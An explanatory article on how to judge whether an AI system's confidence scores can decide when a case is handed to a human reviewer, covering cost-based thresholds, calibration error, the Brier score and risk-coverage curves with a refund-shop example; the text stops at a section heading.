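# Measuring whether a model's confidence is fit to decide when a human takes over

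## What must a confidence score do to decide when a human takes over?

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer or an action, which is a number indicating how likely it is to be right. An organisation can use this score in a handoff gate, a rule that lets the system act alone when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise gives the case to a member of staff. The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, and researchers have since studied the problem under names such as the reject option, selective prediction and deferral.

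An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests, such as one from a customer who reports a damaged parcel and attaches two photos. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to explain its decision model, a language model converted to score a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In the paper's example, the model gives a probability of 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalating and 0.04 to asking for more information. The confidence score is the highest of these, 0.64. The refund goes out if the shop sets its threshold at 0.6, but an employee looks at the request first if the threshold is 0.75.

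Every request then ends in one of four ways, since the agent may be right or wrong and the gate may accept the case or defer it. The best outcome for the shop is an accepted case that the agent got right, because it needs no staff time. If the gate accepts a case that the agent got wrong, the result is an accepted error, which nobody checks before the money is paid. When the gate defers a case, staff are doing their intended job if the agent was wrong and wasting their time if it was right. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines the same four outcomes formally and uses them to define the best and worst possible gates. The best accepts every right answer and defers every wrong one, and the worst does the reverse.

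Real gates fall somewhere between, and figures from Allahyar and colleagues show where one would fall. On a benchmark's calibration sample, their model GLiDE V1.2 answered 81.5 percent of questions correctly. It gave 67.9 percent of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 95.0 percent of those were right. Per 1,000 questions, a gate at 0.8 would therefore accept 645 right answers and 34 wrong ones, and defer 170 right answers and 151 wrong ones. It would stop about four in five of the model's errors, but more than half of the answers it sent to people would already be right. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes.

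### Where the scores come from

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of getting a confidence score out of a language model. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage. This adds almost nothing to the running cost and works even when the operator sees only the model's text, but models tend to state high, round numbers. Another way is to run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. This multiplies the running cost by the number of runs and requires recognising that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Matching actions is harder, because two differently written database queries may return the same result. An operator with access to the model's token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text, can use those directly. An operator with access to the model's internal activations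 can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is right.

Confidence scores do not share a scale, and some were never probabilities of success. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes an extreme case, a controller for an AI agent whose score for its chosen action averaged 0.0014, while 64 percent of its episodes succeeded. A gate that used that score as a probability of success would treat nearly every episode as doubtful. The confidence that models state also varies, so the same threshold can mean quite different things for two models doing the same job. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a comparison of human and model coding of qualitative data, GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a gate set above that level would have sent all its work to a human. Gemini Flash put over 91 percent of its annotations at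 0.7 or higher, and below 0.9 its confidence carried little information.

A gate also differs from a model's own "I don't know", as Allahyar and colleagues explain. Deferral happens after the model has answered, by a rule that the operator sets and can change at any time. "I don't know" is one of the answers the model can choose, and how often it does so depends on its training. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that where developers train prediction and refusal together, changing how often the system refuses can mean retraining the whole system. A shop can use both methods by passing every "I don't know" to an employee and then applying a threshold to the remaining answers.

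### The threshold that the costs imply

Suppose that a review costs c_r and an accepted error costs c_w, that a right answer costs nothing, and that the agent has a probability p of being right in the case at hand. Accepting the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring it costs c_r for certain. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_r, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c_r/c_w.

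This is Chow's rule in its simplest form. Suppose a review takes $5 of an employee's time and a wrong refund loses the shop $20. An error then costs four times as much as a review, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The damaged parcel scored 0.64, so accepting has an expected cost of 0.36 × $20 = $7.20, and the shop should pay the $5 for a review. At a score of 0.9, the expected cost falls to $2, which is less than the cost of a review. The threshold rises as errors become more expensive relative to reviews, reaching 0.9 when an error costs ten times as much as a review and 0.95 when it costs twenty times as much.

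The derivation assumes that reviewers never err and that every case has the same two costs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the second assumption is more a convention in the literature than a fact about applications. A shop that sells both phone covers and laptops has no single c_w. If a wrong refund on a laptop loses $900, the threshold for that request is about 0.994. Most importantly, the rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but the shop has only a score, which may not equal that probability.

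The formula also helps interpret models that decide for themselves when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed or a hotel guest would cancel, along with the accuracy of a simple predictor. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano. By the formula, GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad, though nobody chose those ratios.

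Telling the model the right ratio did not reliably fix this. When the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B stated that an error cost four times as much as escalating, the share of decisions that matched the lowest-cost policy rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8 percent. After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, the share was nearly 100 percent when the prompt supplied an accuracy figure, but about 84 percent when it did not. An explicit gate at least lets the operator see the cost ratio, though it still needs a good estimate of p.

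### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches observed success, so 80 percent of the requests scored 0.8 turn out right. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank successes above failures. Lin and colleagues trace the distinction to statistical work on forecasting, where DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983 separated calibration from what they called refinement.

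*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a clear example of calibration without discrimination. A model is right 60 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. With a threshold of 0.75 the shop's staff would review every request, and with a threshold of 0.5 they would review none. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a review, reviewing everything costs one review per request, while accepting everything costs the equivalent of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 reviews. The cost formula still leads to the better of these two policies, but the shop could review everything without a confidence score.

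Conversely, scores can rank requests perfectly and still be badly wrong as probabilities. Suppose every request that the agent handles correctly gets a score of 0.02, and every request that it gets wrong gets 0.01. A threshold of 0.015 would yield Condessa and colleagues' ideal gate, but a shop that computed its threshold from costs and set it at 0.75 would defer every case.

Real scores are rarely that extreme, but it is common for a score to be reasonably well calibrated and still have weak discrimination, meaning it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cutting the error rate to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. At an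 AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28 percent. They found that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. At a handoff gate, staff would review those discarded right answers unnecessarily. The shop can read a calibrated score as the probability that an answer is right, but the score's discrimination limits how much work the gate can save at a given level of risk.

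### Computing the threshold or searching for it

The shop can compute its threshold from costs, as above. Or it can collect past requests whose right outcome it knows, try every possible threshold on them, and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

Computing a threshold from costs works only if a score of 0.75 means a 75 percent chance of being right. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, says such a threshold needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank the cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that the cost grows with the size of the bias. If the agent's scores are all 0.1 too high, a gate at 0.75 accepts cases with as little as a 65 percent chance of being right. At that margin, the shop takes on an expected loss of $7 to save a $5 review. The bias can also vary across conditions.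 GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from how often it escalated, was 80 percent against an actual 78, but in separate conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

However, the condition is a little weaker than full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. With a gate at 0.75, a score of 0.96 does no harm on requests that succeed 88 percent of the time, because both values are above the gate. A score of 0.78 on requests that succeed 70 percent of the time does harm, even though it is also off by 8 points. The score must cross 0.75 where the true chance of success does, and an average over all confidence levels, such as expected calibration error, is not designed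 to check that.

Searching for a threshold on labelled cases requires only that the scores rank cases accurately, not that they be probabilities, as Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. Doubling every score or squeezing them all into a narrow range changes the value of the best threshold but not the set of cases it accepts. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling chose thresholds on held-out portions of the training data and compared them with the cost formula. The searched threshold gave lower costs on nine of twelve datasets and an identical result on one. The experiment used decision trees to sort cases into two classes and involved no handoff, so it is a precedent but weak evidence about language models. Still, it fits the advice of Hendrickx and colleagues, who consider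 Chow's rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data and prefer a threshold derived from observed error rates and costs.

The table illustrates the difference using the GLiDE results that Allahyar and colleagues report at each threshold. It applies the four-to-one cost ratio per 1,000 questions, with costs in units of one review and all entries rounded.

| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted errors | Deferred | Total cost |
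|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 185 | 0 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 908 | 125 | 92 | 593 |
| 0.6 | 829 | 87 | 171 | 519 |
| 0.7 | 761 | 61 | 239 | 483 |
| 0.8 | 679 | 34 | 321 | 457 |
| 0.9 | 560 | 15 | 440 | 498 |

The threshold with the lowest total loss in the table is 0.8, close to the formula's 0.75, which is roughly what one should expect from a model whose confidence and accuracy differ by only 2.0 percentage points on average. But of the 82 answers with stated confidence between 70 and 80 percent, 27 are wrong, so only about 67 percent are right. Accepting all 82 would produce errors equivalent to 108 reviews, while reviewing them would take 82. A gap of a few points between confidence and accuracy in one band could be chance, and a fresh set of labelled cases would help to settle it. If the gap is real, the formula sets the threshold too low for this model, despite the small average difference.

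A threshold found by searching is tied to the cases the shop used to choose it. Even with a good ranking, it keeps working only if the relation between score and success stays the same. If a model update raises every score by 0.05, the ranking doesn't change, but the old threshold lets through cases it used to stop. The threshold also becomes too lenient if requests get harder while the scores stay the same. A searched threshold also works for only one cost ratio at a time, whereas calibrated probabilities would let the shop calculate separate thresholds for phone covers and laptops without another search.

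Both methods have problems when a single threshold covers different kinds of cases. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that using a global threshold means assuming that confidence is equally reliable everywhere. If a score of 0.8 means 90 percent success on damaged parcels and 60 percent on parcels that never arrived, no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images. The shop could likewise set a threshold for each type of request if it has enough labelled cases of each.

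## What does expected calibration error measure, and what can it hide?

The usual test of a confidence score is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. To calculate it, the shop would take past requests whose right outcome it knows and sort them into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin it compares the mean confidence with the share of requests that the agent got right, and ignores which of the two is larger. ECE is the average of these gaps, in which each bin counts in proportion to its number of cases:

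ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, and acc_b and conf_b are the success rate and mean confidence in that bin. A value of 0 means that mean confidence equals the success rate in every bin.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, proposed expected calibration error (ECE), with ten bins, to compare ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used fifteen bins of equal width and found that neural networks of the time were often badly calibrated, including one image classifier with an ECE of 16.5 percent. Guo and colleagues said calibration matters partly because an automated diagnosis system should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, but ECE doesn't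 test whether the system would refer the right patients.

### A calibrated score that cannot gate

Suppose the agent got 900 of the shop's 1,000 past requests right. The shop can choose between two confidence scores. Score A is 0.90 for every request. Score B is 0.70 for 800 requests and 0.40 for the other 200.

| Score | Confidence | Cases | Right | Success rate | Gap | Adds to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
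| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 800 | 796 | 0.995 | 0.295 | 0.236 |
| B | 0.40 | 200 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.024 |

Score B is more useful than score A for deciding when staff should take over, even though B has an ECE of 0.26 and A has an ECE of 0. A gate using A can only accept every request or defer every request. With B, a threshold of 0.5 sends 200 requests to staff and catches 96 of the 100 errors, leaving 4 among the 800 accepted requests, though staff also have to check 104 refunds that were right.

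B works badly, though, if the shop computes its threshold from costs. If a review costs $5 and an error $20, the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.75, and B never goes above 0.70. The shop would defer every request and spend $5,000 on reviews. With A, it would accept every request and lose $2,000 to errors. With B and a threshold found by searching past cases, it would spend $1,000 on reviews and lose $80 to errors. So B is either the worst choice or the best one, depending on how the shop sets the threshold. B's ECE reflects the risk of computing the threshold from costs, but it doesn't show that the score separates good refunds from bad ones so well.

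In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, a classifier separated two classes perfectly but still had an ECE of 0.14. Their correction reduced the ECE to 0.00, and the separation stayed perfect.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. For score A, the 900 successes each contribute 0.1² = 0.01 and the 100 failures each contribute 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 90, which divided by 1,000 requests gives a Brier score of 0.090. The same calculation gives 0.126 for score B, so A also does better on this measure. If the shop replaces B's two values with their observed success rates, 0.995 and 0.52, B's Brier score drops to 0.054, even though B still separates the same requests.

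A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, which Lin and colleagues include in their survey, explains the reversal:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the success rate at that confidence level, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall success rate, so it grows as the score separates easy cases from hard ones. The base-rate term depends only on how often the agent is right, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both scores. The split is exact when a score takes a few distinct values, as these do.

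| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.0725 | 0.0361 | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| B, relabelled | 0 | 0.0361 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

B had resolution from the start, but a reliability penalty twice as large outweighed it. Relabelling, a kind of repair covered in a later section, removes the penalty without changing the order of the cases. No similar repair can help A, because it gives every case the same value and so the shop can't use it to separate them.

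The table also shows why ECE is a poor target by itself. Developers can bring it to 0 by replacing every confidence score with the system's average success rate, as in A. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* classes calibration errors as improper scores because they leave out refinement, the part of a forecast's quality that comes from telling cases apart. The Brier score is proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

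Even so, a good Brier score doesn't show that a particular gate works well. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that proper scores, such as the Brier score, are mixtures of the losses at many thresholds. The shop uses only one threshold, or a few, and a model's confidence scores can do well on the mixture but badly at the threshold that matters. The uncorrected B shows the reverse, with a poor Brier score but excellent performance at a threshold of 0.5.

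### Errors that vanish in the average

ECE discards the direction of each gap. Score B's mean confidence is 0.64 and its success rate is 0.90, so it is underconfident, with a signed gap of −0.26. A score that was overconfident by 0.26 at every level would have the same ECE. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a paper on predicting which genetic variants cause disease, notes this limit and uses a plot of the bins to determine the direction instead. Direction matters for a handoff gate because underconfidence wastes staff time and overconfidence lets errors through.

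Opposite errors can also cancel inside a bin, even when the gate's threshold falls in that bin. In an example that Rossellini and colleagues use for a different purpose, 750 of 1,000 requests are right and score 0.749, while the other 250 are wrong and score 0.751. A gate at 0.75 accepts all the wrong answers and defers all the right ones, which makes it the worst possible gate in Condessa and colleagues' sense. But with ten bins, every request falls between 0.7 and 0.8. The mean confidence in that bin is 0.7495 and the success rate is 0.75, so the ECE is only 0.0005. Computed at the two exact scores, it would be 0.376.

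Such an extreme score is unlikely in practice. But Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, grouping scores into bins never raises the measured calibration error and can lower it. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Errors can also cancel between groups of cases. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) corrected an image classifier's probabilities, which lowered its ECE from 0.024 to 0.007. When they computed the error separately for each class of image and then averaged, it fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. The shop could have the same problem if its agent is overconfident about parcels that never arrived and underconfident about damaged ones. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*,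 a study of tissue images from several medical centres, calculates calibration separately on each held-out part of the data to stop such errors cancelling. For agents that work in many steps, pooling early and late steps can hide overconfidence in the same way, as a later section discusses.

Small groups of confident errors add little to the ECE, even when nothing cancels. Suppose 1 percent of requests have a confidence of 0.95 but a success rate of only 0.60. They add 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035 to the ECE. In 1,000 requests, this group contains ten cases and four errors, all well above the gate. If each error is a $900 laptop, the four cost $3,600, more than three times the shop's total bill with score B and a searched threshold. The handoff was meant to prevent accepted errors like these, but an ECE of 0.01 would give a reader no reason to suspect them.

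Naeini and colleagues proposed a companion measure, maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses. It would show the 0.35 gap here, but with ten cases in the bin, one extra error moves the gap by 0.1, so the largest gap is often partly due to chance.

A crowded bin can dominate the ECE. Nixon and colleagues observe that neural networks tend to give high confidence, so one or two bins account for most of the ECE. GLiDE, the decision model from the first section, gave 56 percent of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a ten-bin ECE would put over half its weight on the top bin. If an error cost twenty times as much as a review, the right threshold for review would be 0.95, in the middle of that bin. The ECE can't show whether answers at 0.92 are any worse than answers at 0.98.

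Expected calibration error also counts a gap between confidence and accuracy the same wherever it lies on the confidence scale, although a gap changes what the gate does only if it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) compares raw and recalibrated risk scores for image generators and counts how often the choice to allow, flag or intervene would differ. The share peaked at roughly 17 percent, at thresholds between about 0.45 and 0.60. At very low or very high thresholds, few decisions differed because most samples lay clearly on one side. The counts don't show whether the changes improved the decisions.

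A very accurate system can have a low ECE simply because it makes so few errors. Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of only 0.44 percent for a classifier of house numbers that was wrong 1.98 percent of the time. They noted that its miscalibration, relative to its error rate, was comparable to that of the other systems they tested. An ECE of 0.44 percent is not so small compared with the roughly 2 percent of cases that the classifier gets wrong, which are the cases a gate is meant to catch.

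### How bins and sample size change the value

Two analysts can get different ECEs from the same scores if they choose different bins. Wide bins let more errors cancel, which lowers ECE. Narrow bins hold few cases, so chance raises ECE, which counts random gaps in either direction as positive. For a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8, a bin with ten cases will show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance, and a bin with 1,000 cases will show about 0.01.

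Both effects are large enough to mislead. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured the remaining calibration error on 25,000 images. It appeared to be about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. ECE can also overestimate the error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic scores and only 200 test cases. Fifteen-bin ECE, which they call the most popular way to measure calibration, was systematically large even though the true error was zero.

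In their simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2 percent took more than 10,000 labelled cases, and with fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10 percent could be detected reliably. A shop that has checked 500 old refunds by hand therefore can't tell whether an ECE of 0.05 reflects a real fault or just a small sample.

One remedy is to give each bin the same number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the bias, and Nixon and colleagues found that it made rankings of correction methods depend less on the number of bins. Another remedy is a debiased estimator developed by meteorologists. It estimates how much of the gap in each bin is noise and subtracts that amount.

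Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that keeps adding equal-sized bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. For seven of ten models, it picked the same recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error did, while ordinary ECE did so for three. But it assumes that success rises with confidence, and treats any dip as noise. If an agent really does fail more often in some high-confidence range, the method may stop adding bins too early and merge that range with its neighbours. This makes it less suitable for checking a gate than for estimating average error.

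Smooth ECE doesn't use bins, so a score that moves from 0.799 to 0.801 no longer jumps from one bin to another. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes the method as averaging each case's error with those of cases at nearby scores, giving closer ones more weight, and setting the width of the neighbourhood automatically. Errors at neighbouring scores can still cancel. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also criticises the plots that accompany smooth ECE for omitting sharpness, roughly the part of a score's quality that calibration leaves out. The plots made it hard to compare two correction methods that differed mainly in sharpness.

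*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes rankECE, an estimator that uses neither bins nor smoothing. It sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next case's difference, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, positive and negative products tend to cancel, and the average is about zero. If the scores are too high in some region, neighbouring differences there both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. RankECE estimates the squared version of ECE, which is the same as Murphy's reliability term. On average it never exceeds the true value, and in the paper's experiments it came closer than binning did.

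Its guarantee is still modest for a small organisation. With 1,000 cases, the published bound puts the estimate within about 0.10 of its expected value 95 percent of the time. Because the estimate is on a squared scale, 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points between confidence and success. This is a worst-case figure and typical results should be much better, but the bound is far too loose to certify a gap of 2 points.

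No estimator avoids this problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that if a score varies continuously, any method of estimating the squared ECE will be badly wrong for some possible pattern of outcomes, however many cases it uses. An exact score such as 0.81347 almost never occurs twice, so the data are consistent with requests at that score always failing and requests at 0.81348 always succeeding. In practice, people assume that the success rate changes gradually with confidence, which is usually sensible. The problem is also much smaller for a language model that states round percentages, since hundreds of cases may share a confidence of exactly 90 percent.

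### Measures built around decisions

Other researchers start from the decision and study how much a person could lose by relying on a miscalibrated score. Rossellini and colleagues consider a choice between two actions at a threshold τ, which closely matches the handoff gate. In the gate's terms, their loss is τ for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − τ for deferring a right one. At the shop's costs, τ is 0.75 and one unit of loss is worth $20, so accepting a wrong refund costs $15 more than reviewing it would have, and an unnecessary review costs $5.

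They prove that applying the threshold directly to a score adds at most the ECE to the loss from the best possible use of that score. For score B, the limit is 0.26 × $20 = $5.20 per request. The actual added loss from using 0.75 instead of a searched threshold is $5,000 − $1,080 = $3,920 over 1,000 requests, or $3.92 each. For score A, the limit is 0, and the shop can do no better than accept everything and lose $2,000. A low ECE therefore means that the gate wastes little of the information in its score, but the score may contain little information to begin with.

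This guarantee holds for the exact ECE, which is hard to estimate, but not for ordinary binned ECE. In the example with scores of 0.749 and 0.751, binned ECE is 0.0005, yet the avoidable loss is $7.50 per request. Another measure, distance from calibration, is how far the scores would have to move to be perfectly calibrated. It is easier to estimate than exact ECE, but here it is at most 0.001, because moving every score to 0.75 would calibrate them perfectly. Rossellini and colleagues use the example to show that scores with a tiny distance from calibration can still lead to terrible decisions.

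They propose cutoff calibration error instead. For each range of confidence, the signed differences between outcome and score are added up and divided by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value across all ranges. One of those ranges, from the threshold up to 1, contains exactly the accepted cases. In the 0.749 and 0.751 example the error is about 0.19, so it detects the fault that binned ECE misses. It can also be estimated from a reasonable sample without assumptions about how smoothly success varies.

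The guarantee is also narrower, because it only bounds what the shop could gain by correcting the score in a way that preserves its order. With a single gate, such a correction amounts to moving the threshold. The shop's original choice was between searching for a threshold and computing one from costs. Searching can therefore save at most twice the cutoff calibration error compared with computing.

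Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that considering only order-preserving corrections overlooks other kinds of miscalibration. Rossellini and colleagues had argued that the restriction is common sense, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. That seems right for most gates, except when a score is overconfident in a narrow range near the top, as with the 1 percent of requests that score 0.95 but succeed only 60 percent of the time. The best rule there might defer those requests and accept the ones that score just below them. Cutoff calibration error does include the range around 0.95, but those requests add only 0.0035, so the problem is easy to miss.

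Bairaktari and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every decision and every correction. They show that this is impossible if people treat each score as an exact probability. Among finitely many cases with distinct scores, someone who already knows the outcomes can always match each score to its own outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster seems to have missed large gains. If the user instead rounds the score to a limited precision before deciding, many cases share each value and this matching is no longer possible. The loss is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded scores. The number of bins that balances the errors grows with the cube root of the sample size, so 1,000 cases support on the order of ten bins. Their own measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, gives the same kind of guarantee with a smaller estimation error.

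The shop's gate should use scores only at the precision the shop has tested. If the shop checked calibration in bins of width 0.1, it has no evidence for treating 0.749 and 0.751 differently. Rounding both down to 0.7 would defer all 1,000 requests in the example and cost $5,000. That is a poor result, but without rounding, the gate at 0.75 would cost $8,750.

### When a gate needs calibrated numbers

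Calibration matters most when the shop computes its threshold from costs. Doing so with B would add $4,000 of reviews that were not worth their cost. Calibration also matters when those costs change. After relabelling, B's values of 0.995 and 0.52 lead to the right policy at any cost ratio. If an error costs less than about twice as much as a review, the shop should accept everything. If it costs more than 200 times as much, the shop should review everything, and in between it should review only the 200 doubtful requests. The shop can't work out these cutoffs from the original values of 0.70 and 0.40.

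Calibrated scores also let the shop plan for mistakes before anyone checks the accepted requests. Adding up the chances of error across all 800 gives an expected total of about 4. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Calibrating Conditional Risk* for estimating the expected loss on each input and deferring when it is high. They prove that the estimate improves as the estimated probabilities get closer to the true ones for each input.

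That requirement is stricter than a low ECE, and score A does not meet it. In one of their image experiments, taking probabilities from a stronger network cut the average error in predicted loss from 0.96 to 0.28. Rescaling those probabilities with a standard calibration method raised the error to 1.71. Better probabilities for individual cases help a gate, but calibration does not always produce them.

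People also read the confidence scores. Guo and colleagues argue that humans have a natural intuition for probabilities, and that a good confidence estimate helps them decide whether to trust a system. An employee who opens a deferred request marked 0.40 may reasonably assume that the agent is more likely wrong than right and lean towards overruling it. But with score B, the agent is right on 52 percent of those requests.

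## What do selective risk and the risk–coverage curve show?

Selective risk is the error rate among the requests a gate accepts, so it counts only the mistakes that nobody checks. Expected calibration error, by contrast, averages over all requests, including those the gate would send to staff. A gate can reach a low selective risk by accepting only a few easy requests, so selective risk means little without coverage, the share of requests the gate accepts.

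Suppose the shop has n past requests whose right outcome it knows. At a given threshold,

coverage = (requests at or above the threshold) / n

selective risk = (wrong requests at or above the threshold) / (requests at or above the threshold)

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined selective risk and coverage and described the trade-off between them as a curve. At one end, the system answers everything and makes its usual share of errors. At the other, it never errs and answers whatever share of cases that allows. They proved that on some data this share is zero, even for linear classifiers, a simple and common type. A shop that insists on no accepted errors may likewise end up reviewing every case.

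Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the same idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They preferred to set a limit on the error rate rather than compute a threshold from costs, because costs are often hard to specify. Their example was deciding when an autopilot should disengage.

### A curve from ten requests

The table ranks ten past requests by a confidence score, called score C here, and applies the two formulas after each one.

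| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.4 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 0.8 | 2 | 0.250 |
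| 9 | 0.58 | wrong | 0.9 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.47 | right | 1.0 | 3 | 0.300 |

Each row corresponds to a confidence threshold the shop could set. A threshold of 0.75 accepts the six requests with the highest confidence, and the model gets one of them wrong, so coverage is 0.6 and selective risk is 1/6. Plotting selective risk against coverage for all ten rows gives the risk–coverage curve.

The curve can fall as well as rise. The wrong answer at rank 4 raises selective risk from 0 to 0.25, and the three right answers after it lower it again. Risk changes sharply at the left end of any curve because one error counts for a lot among so few cases. The right end is always the model's overall error rate, here 0.3, whichever score is used.

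Tied scores leave gaps in the curve. Score A from the last section, which gave every request 0.90, has only one real point, at full coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, handles ties by averaging over random orderings of the tied cases, so the result does not depend on the order of the file. The shop cannot set a gate at the points this fills in unless it picks among the tied requests at random.

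### A curve from 1,218 medical questions

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, reports a risk–coverage curve for a language model that reads articles about randomized trials. For each question, the model decides whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. The aim is to let a person preparing a systematic review accept the confident answers and check the rest by hand. The model answered 89 of the 1,218 test questions incorrectly, an overall error rate of 0.0731.

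| Share accepted | Accepted | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Deferred | Errors among deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,218 | 89 | 0.0731 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 975 | 25 | 0.0256 | 243 | 64 |
| 35 percent | 427 | 0 | 0 | 791 | 89 |

At 80 percent coverage, the gate sends 243 answers to a person, and 64 of them are wrong. About one in four of these answers is wrong, compared with one in 39 of the accepted answers, so the score separates hard questions from easy ones. The gate stops 72 percent of the errors, but the reviewer also checks 179 answers that were already right.

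The differences between rows show how many reviews it takes to catch each additional error. Lowering coverage from 100 to 80 percent takes 243 reviews and catches 64 errors, or 3.8 reviews per error. Lowering it further to 35 percent takes another 548 reviews to catch the remaining 25 errors, or 22 reviews per error. At the shop's cost ratio, where an error costs as much as four reviews, the gate at 80 percent would hardly be worth having, because its total cost equals that of 343 reviews, against 356 for accepting everything. If an error cost as much as 20 reviews, the same gate would cut the total from 1,780 to 743, compared with 791 for the stricter gate.

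The 427 most confident answers contain no errors, but the true error rate may still be above zero, as a later section explains. Li did not compute an interval for any of these points.

### Choosing a point on the curve

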